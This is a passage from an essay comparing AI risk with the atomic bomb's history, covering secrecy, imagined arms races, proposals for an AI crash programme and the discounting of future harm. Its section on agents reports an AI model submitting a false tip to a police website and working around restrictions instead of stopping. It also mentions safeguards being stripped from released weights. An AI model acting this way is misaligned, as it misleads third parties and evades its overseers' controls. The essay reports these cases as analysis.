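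Sacher and colleagues found something similar with unemployment. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the correlation was almost equally strong. The public and the staff apparently reason in much the same way about what powerful AI would do to jobs, but have different expectations of how powerful it will be. Nobody asked them about extinction, where their reasoning may differ more because, unlike unemployment, superintelligence is something no one has experienced.

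The American public doesn't seem to ignore the danger of AI. Most people have heard of it, say they are concerned and want companies to go more slowly. They probably underestimate how soon AI will be able to do most of what people do, which could make them too relaxed about how soon they must deal with a danger they already believe in. That mistake is easier to correct than disbelief, because people can see for themselves what AI does. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in late September 2026, the share of Americans expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% in about a month.

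## What scientists did with their foresight, and the argument for racing

Someone who believes AI is dangerous still has to decide what to do about it. The physicists who foresaw the atomic bomb never agreed on how to respond. Szilard himself tried to hide the idea, warned a government, helped build the bomb and petitioned against using it. Other scientists left the project or passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Ord thinks the scientists understood the major issues and had some notable successes, but didn't obviously do good overall.

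### The secret patent

When Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, he wanted to keep it secret. He wrote later that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read H. G. Wells. The British government would keep the patent secret only if one of its departments held it, so he gave it to the Admiralty in 1936.

Grace couldn't establish whether Szilard meant his patent to stop the idea of a chain reaction from spreading or to bring it to the military's attention. According to MIRI, which published her report, the patent did neither. Landau thought of a chain reaction independently in 1934, and the patent played no part in Britain's decision to take the bomb seriously. Ord suggests that British ownership might have mattered if nuclear technology had developed much more slowly, but no government fighting a world war would have stopped work on a bomb because someone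 else held the patent.

### Keeping results out of the journals

Szilard also tried to persuade physicists not to publish. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he expected Fermi and Joliot-Curie to think of a chain reaction too. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and take precautions. Ord noticed the same misunderstanding at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where AI developers used "conservative" to mean expecting slow progress and safety researchers used it to mean expecting fast progress.

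In March, Szilard and Teller outvoted Fermi, who accepted the decision to withhold publication. Joliot-Curie refused to do the same, and his team in Paris published in March and April. MIRI says these publications led several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes.

A single refusal was enough to defeat the campaign. If five teams have the same dangerous result and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one publishes is about 67%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. They recommend that people in this position vote, as the three physicists in New York did, but Joliot-Curie wasn't part of that vote. Some scientists also opposed secrecy on principle. Bohr thought science had to be completely open and rise above national disputes.

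Szilard had more success in 1940, first by persuading Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons down, and the main candidates were graphite and heavy water (water made with heavy hydrogen). Fermi had found that graphite would work. German physicists measured it wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. If Fermi had published, they might have noticed their mistake. But Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently didn't notice.

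The other success was withholding research on plutonium. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper on how to turn uranium-238 into an explosive. Szilard saw that this would let a country avoid separating isotopes, and Turner agreed to delay publication. The delay did not stop the Germans, who worked out the same idea by July. It may have held up the Soviet programme, whose scientists learned about plutonium only from spy reports in 1943.

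Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb because the names of well-known physicists had started disappearing from the journals. MIRI judges that, overall, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference, because that project fell far behind for other reasons.

### The letter to Roosevelt

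Grace found little support for the usual story that the letter Szilard persuaded Einstein to sign "eventually led to the creation of the Manhattan Project", as Physics World puts it. The letter did prompt Roosevelt to set up a committee, but the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. The British calculations and Oliphant deserve most of the credit for that. Szilard himself said after the war that if Congress knew the true history, it would create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give the first one to Oliphant.

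The committee may even have slowed progress. Briggs was able to file away the British report only because he ran the committee that received it. The most famous warning in this history reached the person it was meant for, and he believed it enough to act, but it achieved very little for two years.

### The race against Germany

Many of the scientists who built the bomb did so because they feared Germany would have one first. Frisch and Peierls wrote in their 1940 memorandum that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, and that the most effective reply was to threaten Germany with another. People often asked Frisch later why he hadn't dropped the idea and told nobody. He answered that there was a war on, that the idea was reasonably obvious, and that some German scientists had very probably had it too.

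The fear that Germany would build a bomb first was sensible. By spring 1942 German physicists had run a reactor experiment that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Germany also spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it could have paid for a serious attempt at a bomb.

But in June 1942 the German government decided against a full effort to build a bomb. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, gives three reasons. Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. And Heisenberg could not guarantee that fission would stay under control. The German physicists also didn't push very hard. After the war Heisenberg realised that their 1942 result could have justified a much bigger programme,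 but nobody had argued for one. The physicists went on studying reactors and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Roosevelt approved the full-scale American plants in December 1942, six months after the German decision.

Belfield concludes that the scientists hastened a dangerous technology, perhaps by a decade, because of a mistake. He doubts that the United States would have spent so much on a bomb in peacetime. If nobody had built one until the mid-1950s, Stalin would have been dead, and governments might have found it easier to agree on international control. He admits that this last step is guesswork. The two superpowers might instead have raced each other to the bomb in the 1950s, without either having seen what it does to a city.

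Ord thinks racing was a reasonable way to make sure Hitler wasn't the only person with atomic weapons. But he accepts that signs of the American work slightly sped up the German programme, so racing probably made a German bomb more likely, while making it less likely that Germany alone would have one.

Ord and Belfield disagree less than it seems, because Belfield also says the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning on what they knew at the time. Suppose that facing a German bomb without having one would have been ten times as bad as developing nuclear weapons sooner, and that racing would have prevented half of that harm. Racing would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb was above 20%. A well-informed physicist could easily have put the chance higher in 1940, but by the end of 1944 it was close to zero.

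It is harder to defend how little the Allies spied on Germany's bomb programme before D-Day, given the great trouble they took to sabotage German heavy water. In 1943, some leading American physicists were so worried that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material that they began theoretical work on doing the same. They worked out which isotopes were easiest to make and which the body would absorb most readily, before deciding that Germany was unlikely to try. Better information might have spared them this work. But Ord thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its own programme if it had known in 1942 how far the Americans had got.

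Einstein said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail to develop a bomb. He was describing what he would have done with information he didn't have, though people quote the remark as evidence that his letter was a mistake. He probably also blamed himself for too much, since the letter achieved little.

### Rotblat, Fuchs and Hall

The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the project to deter Germany. In autumn 1944 a British colleague told him that Germany no longer had a bomb programme, and Rotblat resigned. According to Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, Rotblat was the only scientist to resign for this reason, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him telling the others why he had left.

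Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, and he hadn't expected it to. Its effects came later, when he helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. It is more troubling that so few people joined him. A commenter on Belfield's essay points out that the other scientists at Los Alamos could have learned what Rotblat knew. Many of them had said they were there because of Germany, and they kept working after that reason had gone. Robert Wilson, who led a group at Los Alamos, half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered, but he stayed and later regretted it.

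Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both worked at Los Alamos, responded to the danger by giving the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb, Hall from October 1944. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and Soviet recruiters found that physicists responded better to appeals to "the good of the world" than to money. Hall said later that he had been afraid of an American monopoly. Bohr took a similar worry to Roosevelt and Churchill, but Hall decided by himself what to do.

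If the usual estimate is right, the spies brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. Whether this made the world safer depends on what the United States would have done with a longer monopoly and what Stalin would have done without a bomb. Nobody can check either. The earlier Soviet bomb still counts against the race with Germany, because the scientists built the bomb to keep it from Hitler, and Ord thinks their technical work did quite a lot to help Stalin get it.

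### Other races against nobody

Belfield's other main example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s Ellsberg worked at RAND on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks, and he and a colleague, both in their late twenties, didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't think they would live to collect it. Belfield has heard people who worry about AI say the same about their pensions.

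In 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four. The United States had about forty. Belfield mentions other cases too:

| Feared rival | What people believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet bombers, mid-1950s | Hundreds of long-range bombers | About 30 of the newest type in 1956 |
| Soviet missiles, around 1960 | Several hundred | Four |
| American biological weapons, 1970s | The United States was ahead and would cheat on the treaty banning them | It had ended its programme |

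In the first case the United States built more than 2,500 bombers, and in the last the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Readers of the essay objected that Belfield had picked cases that suited him. People also underestimate real rivals, as Groves did with the Soviet bomb. Belfield replied that he was claiming only that imagined races happen and that people should check for them, not that they are more common than real ones. His cases do show that clever people with access to secrets can be completely wrong about whether they are in a race.

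### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2022 Belfield feared that people worried about AI would one day call for an American crash programme because they thought China might get there first. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, more or less did so in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd to leave this to a start-up, and asked readers to imagine the country developing atomic bombs by "letting Uber just improvise".

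Aschenbrenner compares the few people who expect human-level AI soon to Szilard. Colleagues mocked Szilard's appeals for secrecy, but as experimental results came in, more scientists accepted that a bomb was possible, and then the government acted. Aschenbrenner expects the same to happen with AI. He predicts that the leading labs will merge more or less voluntarily, Congress will pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site.

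He says that his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also calls the project the only sane option. He has four main reasons:

- Private companies can't keep foreign spies from stealing their models.
- A company's chief executive shouldn't command something as powerful as an army.
- Competing companies will be tempted to neglect safety.
- A country with a clear lead could spend part of it on making AI safe, then get other countries to accept limits.

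As of late 2026 the labs are still separate companies, though his deadline hasn't passed.

The history supports some of Aschenbrenner's argument. Governments did ignore the bomb at first and then commit to it very quickly, and he is right that the early American committee was incompetent. But the Soviet Union got thousands of pages of the Manhattan Project's documents, despite its fences, censors and secret town in the desert. Ord estimates that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within two months to two years, which would leave it with little of a lead.

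A longer lead might not be enough either. The American monopoly on the bomb was about as clear a lead as any country could hope for, and the Soviet Union still didn't accept international control.

Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. It also assumes that an American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. And if superintelligence would let a dictator rule permanently, as Aschenbrenner fears, that dictator could be American as well as Chinese.

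Officials have taken up the comparison anyway. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" human-level AI. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But the order is about using AI for scientific research, which is far from a crash programme to build superintelligence. It told the Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, to combine its supercomputers and data into a platform for that research.

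Some people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI think a Manhattan Project for AI would be a mistake. Fortune (2025) reported that the former Google head Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety opposed one and preferred deterrence and international cooperation. They warned that officials in an AI race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind, much as some people during the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

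Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, made a similar point when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that the bigger threat was an arms race with China, in which "actors will take terribly excessive safety risks". Axios paraphrased this as a warning about governments, but it could apply just as well to companies. Zhao's example was the Manhattan Project, which went ahead with its first test when its scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere.

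That example doesn't fit very well. Most of the physicists were confident that the air couldn't burn, and Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so fear of falling behind Germany wasn't the reason they took whatever risk remained. The study of radioactive poisons is a better example, because the physicists considered something terrible mainly because they imagined a rival was already doing it.

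But Zhao's worry doesn't depend on the example. In the calculation about Germany above, racing was worthwhile at a 20% chance of a rival bomb because speeding up the technology was only a tenth as bad as facing a rival who had it alone. Speeding up superintelligence is much worse if the race itself could end in disaster for everyone, including the winner. If it is half as bad as facing a rival who has superintelligence alone, racing only breaks even when the rival is otherwise certain to succeed. Someone can therefore agree with Ord about 1940 and still oppose a race for superintelligence now.

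People who favour racing would reply that slowing down alone doesn't remove the danger if China carries on. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* but wrote that the United States should keep its edge and avoid slowing down while competitors advance. This is a serious objection to an American pause that China doesn't join, but it depends on evidence that China would carry on, and it isn't a reason for the United States to speed up. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd to anyone who had taken in what was at stake.

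### How to tell whether a rival is racing

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and they think China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest that it wants to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would gain from lighter regulation. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. But if American officials talk about a race for long enough, China may decide it has to join one.

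None of this rules out a secret programme. Congress would have seen no sign of an atomic bomb project in 1943. To tell whether a rival is racing, an observer has to look for evidence that would be much less likely if it were not. Excellent Chinese AI models don't meet this test, because companies competing for customers would build them anyway. Sputnik had the same weakness as evidence of a missile gap. It showed that the Soviet Union could build large rockets, but Americans took it as a sign that the Soviets were building hundreds.

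Belfield suggests tracking researchers, computing power and government spending. Each could be informative, but each also has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Why it would suggest a race | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Top researchers stop publishing | This is how Soviet scientists detected the American bomb effort | Companies hide results from competitors |
| One state project takes over most of the advanced chips | Ordinary customers would lose access to them | A shortage of chips |
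| The state spends about 0.4% of GDP a year on one AI project | This was the Manhattan Project's peak | Subsidies for industry in general |
| Companies stop releasing their best models for anyone to download | A state seeking a decisive lead wouldn't give its models away | Companies want to charge for them |

Several of these together would be far more convincing than any one. The spending test works only for governments, because American companies already spend more than that share of GDP on AI without a state project. AI capabilities are also harder to assess than missile stockpiles. An analyst in 1961 could be fairly sure what four missiles amounted to, whereas two analysts looking at the same data centre may disagree about what the models inside it can do.

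Belfield also advises suspicion when the evidence for a race is secret. During the missile gap, officials sidelined doubters in the Army and Navy and gave the estimate that disproved the gap a classification above Top Secret. Ellsberg came to think his access to secrets had misled him, because he and his colleagues had spent years on an imaginary threat while the real ones got worse.

It would also help to decide in advance what evidence would end the race. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany was out of the race, and the United States didn't slow its missile programme when it learned it was ahead by ten to one.

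## Where AI and nuclear weapons differ

Critics of the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb have mostly attacked policies based on it, such as a crash programme or an inspectorate like the IAEA. Many of their objections are good, but a difference that would make an inspectorate unworkable may have no bearing on whether insiders' warnings are right. Premise 5, that AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respects the other premises depend on, fails only where a difference undermines one of those premises, and some differences instead strengthen the case for caution.

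### Finished physics and a clear goal

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, a 2019 essay by Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, responds to calls for a crash programme for AI. Its most important point is that the Manhattan Project needed very little new basic physics, because by 1942 it could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear research. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, remembered the wartime work as "mostly engineering" (quoted in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*). That slightly exaggerates, since the designers discovered partway through that plutonium wouldn't work in a gun-type bomb. But nobody has a theory of intelligence, in animals or machines, comparable to the physics behind the bomb, so Martin and Halina thought a crash programme for AI would be a much riskier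 investment.

Physicists could calculate a critical mass from known principles, while AI forecasters mostly extend trends, which weakens premise 1. This objection is weaker than it would have been in 2019, because AI has improved enormously since then without a comparable theory. Lacking a theory makes it harder to predict when superintelligence will arrive, but it is no reason to expect superintelligence to be safe. 1933 may also be a better comparison with the present than 1942, because Szilard thought of the chain reaction that year, when physicists knew of no element that would support one.

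The Manhattan Project also had a clear goal, and its scientists knew after the Trinity test that they had succeeded. AI researchers don't agree on how they would recognise general intelligence in a machine, so a forecast of "human-level AI by 2030" is hard to score, and two insiders who both make it may expect different things.

Martin and Halina's other three differences concern how the Manhattan Project was run. The war brought most of the relevant experts together under military discipline, while AI experts worked, and still work, for competing companies. The other two differences hold less well now. The project cost about $30 billion in 2019 money, and no AI project was then close to that, but American companies now spend a larger share of GDP on AI than the project did at its peak. Fear of a Nazi bomb made the physicists hurry, and Martin and Halina thought concerns about AI "don't quite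 reach that scale", but a commission set up by Congress has since called for a race to human-level AI.

The Franck Report anticipated an arms race and the difficulty of international control, but its authors had no say in how the government used the bomb. Martin and Halina accept that AI is similar in this one respect, and they expect AI researchers to have just as little influence. This supports premise 2 but counts against the conclusion, since people can foresee a harm and still fail to get anyone to prevent it.

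Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and which needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The grid is probably the better guide to how AI will spread through the economy. But it is little help in assessing the insiders' main fear, because that fear depends on AI doing research into better AI, and the grid has no similar ability to improve itself.

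### What restraint would cost

Unlike a bomb, which has one use, AI has a great many. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, makes this its first objection. A country that decides not to build bombs gives up a weapon, but one that decided not to build AI would give up medical research, software and much else. This difference weakens the conclusion, because avoiding the future harm would mean giving up more in the present. It doesn't affect premises 1 to 3, and premise 4 is also unaffected because a near-certain harm would still deserve weight.

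AI is more fairly compared with nuclear fission in general, which people also expected to do a lot of good. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal committee expected power stations within a few years, new research tools and perhaps treatments for cancer. The committee wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that if atomic energy had only one conceivable use, the incentive for complete prohibition "might be very great". Some people wanted to suppress the whole subject anyway, but the committee proposed its world authority instead.

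AI's benefits will probably be much larger than those of fission, which now supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. But how much people would lose through restraint depends on what governments restrain. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow the most advanced automated AI development. People could still use existing models during a slowdown, but they would go without whatever the next models could have done in that time.

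### Who drew the line

It is easier to restrict only the dangerous part of a technology when everyone can see where that part begins. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use and that AI has none. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. The United States therefore pursues agreements with nearly 50 countries under which they get reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium themselves. By contrast, an AI system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

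Historians reply that negotiators drew those nuclear lines. Röhrlich argues that such thresholds emerge from political, legal and technical bargaining, not just from the technology itself. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the first attempt to draw one, is consistent with this view. It described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

The committee hoped that "denaturing", or mixing the explosive isotope with others that make it harder to use in a bomb, would make some material safe to hand out. According to a Department of State press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), public questions about denaturing led Groves to gather Manhattan Project scientists to consider how much safety it gave. They finished within two weeks of the plan's publication.

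The physics of enrichment supports the historians. Power stations typically use uranium with about 4% uranium-235, bombs use around 90%, and the same machines can produce both. By the standard formula for separation work, assuming 0.3% uranium-235 is left in the waste, a plant that has reached 4% has done about two thirds of the work of reaching 90%. At 20%, which some research reactors use, it has done about nine tenths. France has extracted plutonium from spent fuel for decades to make fuel for its power stations, although Klyman and Piliero also say that such extraction has no peaceful purpose. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants that Iran said were for peaceful use.

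The contrast between a clear nuclear line and a missing AI one is much too simple, but the historians' reply doesn't show that anyone could draw a workable line for AI. Nuclear negotiators could argue over a uranium enrichment percentage that inspectors can measure, and they knew roughly what each percentage made possible. AI negotiators could pick an amount of computation, but nobody has a theory that predicts how much makes a model dangerous.

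### Waiting for a Hiroshima

After August 1945 nobody could doubt that the atomic bomb worked or what it did to a city. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI has not yet caused mass deaths, and they hope governments will regulate it without a similar catastrophe happening first. Hatz found several scholars who shared the concern that the world has no consensus about AI comparable to the one after Hiroshima.

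Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Several of the people who shaped early nuclear policy believed they couldn't prevent the spread. The failure of the Baruch plan showed that a demonstration can establish what a technology does and still leave governments as divided as before about how to respond.

The lack of an AI equivalent of Hiroshima is also no evidence against the AI insiders. Frisch and Peierls were right about the bomb in 1940, before any demonstration. But without such an event, the disagreement over AI stays open, because neither side can point to something that the other has to accept. That is a problem for premise 3, which requires the public to rely on insiders' word.

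Some AI harms may never produce a sudden event like a nuclear attack. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC), compares AI with nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests long after the explosions. The article warns that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) likewise expects human-level AI to add to the existing balance of power, as earlier technologies without an explosive effect did.

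The AI Frontiers critics also argue that AI's military value grows by degrees, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't, and even a crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the idea unproven.

If AI harms build up slowly, people can observe them and correct their mistakes, so they have less need to act on insiders' testimony alone. But slow harms are also easy to put off dealing with, because little changes from one stage to the next. Some insiders instead fear losing control of AI. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first demonstration of that danger that convinced everyone would also kill everyone. Waiting for proof would then be a worse policy than it was for the bomb, which destroyed two cities but left governments time to think.

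### Companies instead of an army

The Army kept the Manhattan Project secret from almost all of Congress. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk*, this secrecy also hid the project's cost overruns.

AI companies sell their models to the public and publish some of their research. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of 51 notable models built by companies in 2023, against two built by governments. Public access to models and research narrows the knowledge gap that premise 1 depends on, although unreleased models keep it from closing. It also helps premise 3, because outsiders can test whether a current model behaves as badly as insiders say, which nobody could have done with the bomb in 1944. AI insiders can also speak more freely. Coxon explained publicly online why he had left Anthropic, whereas Rotblat agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos.

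Private ownership makes AI development harder to stop than the Manhattan Project, which Roosevelt could have ended with an order. No single person can stop frontier AI, and the companies would lose money by stopping. But legislators know about the AI industry, so they can regulate it.

### Agents that act without orders

Apart from accidents, a bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it, whereas AI agents can take actions that nobody chose. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form to say it might have information about one of the killings, although it had none.

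The site marked the message as spam, so it never reached detectives. The police learned of it more than eleven weeks later, when Anthropic told them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases the company had found as minimal.

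That seems right, and a false tip in a spam folder is very far from a catastrophe. Somebody asked the model to perform tasks on random pages, so it wasn't acting entirely unprompted, but nobody asked it to mislead the police. In most of the cases Anthropic reported, Claude met a restriction that kept it from finishing a task and worked around it instead of stopping.

Nuclear weapons can also go wrong without anyone choosing it, as when the American bomber broke up over North Carolina. But a coded lock on a bomb only has to keep people out, while a lock for an AI agent would also have to withstand the agent's own attempts to open it. Klyman and Piliero quote the former White House official Jason Matheny, who wants an equivalent of the bomb lock for AI that rivals could share, as the Americans shared theirs with the Soviet Union.

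This difference affects premise 2 more than any other. Snow's prediction that bombs would go off within ten years failed partly because leaders and officers held back, and eighty years without nuclear war have depended on the same restraint. An AI agent that acts against its developers' wishes could do harm without any official deciding to use it. The nuclear record is therefore less reassuring about AI than it first appears. It also gives less support to AI insiders, because atomic scientists never had to predict what a weapon would do on its own.

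Some of the critics' preferred remedies also wouldn't help much against AI agents that act without being told to. Klyman and Piliero want rules for how states behave, modelled on a 1972 agreement that limited dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet ships. Such rules can restrain people who would misuse AI, but they don't directly restrain the agents themselves. The two also propose that companies assess the risks of advanced systems in secure facilities before releasing them, which is better suited to this danger.

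### Uranium, chips and copies

Enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and give off radiation, whereas a trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) identifies the speed at which AI spreads as the key difference from nuclear technology. Once a company releases a model's weights, Klyman and Piliero write, very little can prevent the model from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with extra training.

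Inspectors also have less to measure with AI. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked the same from outside, the SS-20 and the SS-25, and a treaty with the United States banned only the SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how experts developed equipment that distinguished the two missiles by the neutrons they gave off. No instrument can detect a dangerous AI model in this way.

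The advanced chips that companies use to train AI are the nearest counterpart to uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) argues that computing power largely determines what AI can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences the force of a bomb. Few companies can make such chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

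The AI Frontiers critics answer that smugglers have already taken large numbers of restricted chips to China, and that other manufacturers will catch up. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If the computation required for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,000 in five years. The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235, by contrast, is the same as it was in 1945. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), border guards also can't detect chips as they can nuclear material, because chips aren't radioactive.

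Controlling uranium also looked nearly hopeless at first. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee cited an estimate that guarding against theft from one enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, and it concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security. A belief that the Soviet Union had little uranium misled the CIA, and the Soviets still built a bomb. Hatz cites one researcher, Baker, who thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear arms control if governments focus on chips and prepare early.

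The argument rests on an unstated assumption that the measures society takes would reduce the harm. Easy copying weakens this assumption, but it also makes early action more valuable. Governments have dismantled most of the nuclear warheads that existed in the mid-1980s, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. Any controls on a dangerous model would have to work before its weights got out, and preferably before anyone trained it.

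### Effects on the argument

| Difference | Premise affected | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no finished theory and no agreed test of success | 1 | Weakens |
| AI has many valuable uses | None directly; raises the costs in the conclusion | Weakens, but less if restraint covers only the most advanced models |
| AI has had no Hiroshima | 3 | Weakens for gradual harms; strengthens the case for acting early against loss of control |
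| Companies build AI and sell it openly | 1 and 3 | Weakens 1; strengthens 3, because outsiders can check some warnings |
| AI agents can act without orders | 2 | Strengthens the worry, but makes the physicists' record less relevant |
| Software copies freely | The unstated premise that the measures would work | Weakens, but makes early action more valuable |

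## Weighing near-certain future harm against present costs

Premise 4 is that a near-certain harm deserves weight now even though it lies in the future. This is a claim about how to count harm, so the differences between AI and nuclear weapons don't affect it. But the conclusion is that people should accept present costs, so it also matters how much weight the harm deserves.

### Lateness and doubt

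A future harm can count for less because it may never happen, or because it happens later. A standard formula keeps these apart:

expected present harm = *pH* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

Here *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* is its size, *t* is the number of years until it happens, and *r* is the annual discount rate, which sets how much weight the harm loses for each year of delay. Suppose a policy may cause 100,000 deaths in 20 years. The table gives the number of certain deaths today that would count as equally bad:

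| Probability | *r* = 0 | *r* = 3% | *r* = 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90,000 | 49,800 | 23,300 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 5,500 | 2,600 |

US government guidance from 2003 told agencies to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%, so neither is extreme. Even at 7%, a 20-year delay divides the weight of a harm by less than four, while lowering its probability from 0.9 to 0.1 divides it by nine. The delay would have to be about 33 years at 7%, or 74 years at 3%, to make as much difference. So if someone warns of a disaster within 20 years, people who disagree about whether to act probably disagree mostly about its probability, *p*.

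Choosing a high discount rate because the future is uncertain counts that uncertainty twice, since *p* already accounts for the chance that the harm never happens.

### Why a later death might count for less

Economists often break the discount rate into parts with the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

The first part, *δ* (delta), is pure time preference, or how much less we care about something just because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is *g*, and *η* (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. With *δ* at 1%, *η* at 1 and *g* at 2% a year, *r* is 3%.

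The *ηg* term is a good reason to discount money. If our grandchildren are richer than we are, losing $100 will hurt them less. But dying is no less bad for someone with a higher income, so growth gives us no reason to discount deaths. The argument over whether to discount deaths is mostly about *δ*.

Ramsey thought *δ* should be zero. In 1928 he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. It seems absurd to say that the wound matters less because of its date. Even a small *δ* also has enormous effects over long periods. At 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would count as much as more than 700 million deaths today.

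The best argument for a positive *δ* is that people alive now would have to give up too much under a zero rate. Suppose giving up $1,000 this year would make somebody $1 a year better off for ever. With no discounting and no growth, the total gain would eventually exceed the sacrifice, and the same is true of almost any other sacrifice for a permanent gain. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that people may morally favour themselves and those close to them to some extent. Others say a democratic government should respect its voters' preferences, and most voters care more about the near future.

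In a survey of about 200 economists, published in 2018, the most common answer for *δ* was zero and the median was 0.5%. At 0.5%, the 90,000 expected deaths in the example count as about 81,500. So a person can accept some pure time preference and still give a near-certain harm 20 years away most of its weight.

Another argument for discounting is practical. If a government can save a life for $1 million either today or in 20 years, it could invest the money at 5% a year and save two and a half lives later. This may be a good reason to delay spending, but later deaths matter just as much, and waiting doesn't work if the harm can no longer be prevented by then.

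### Ten per cent

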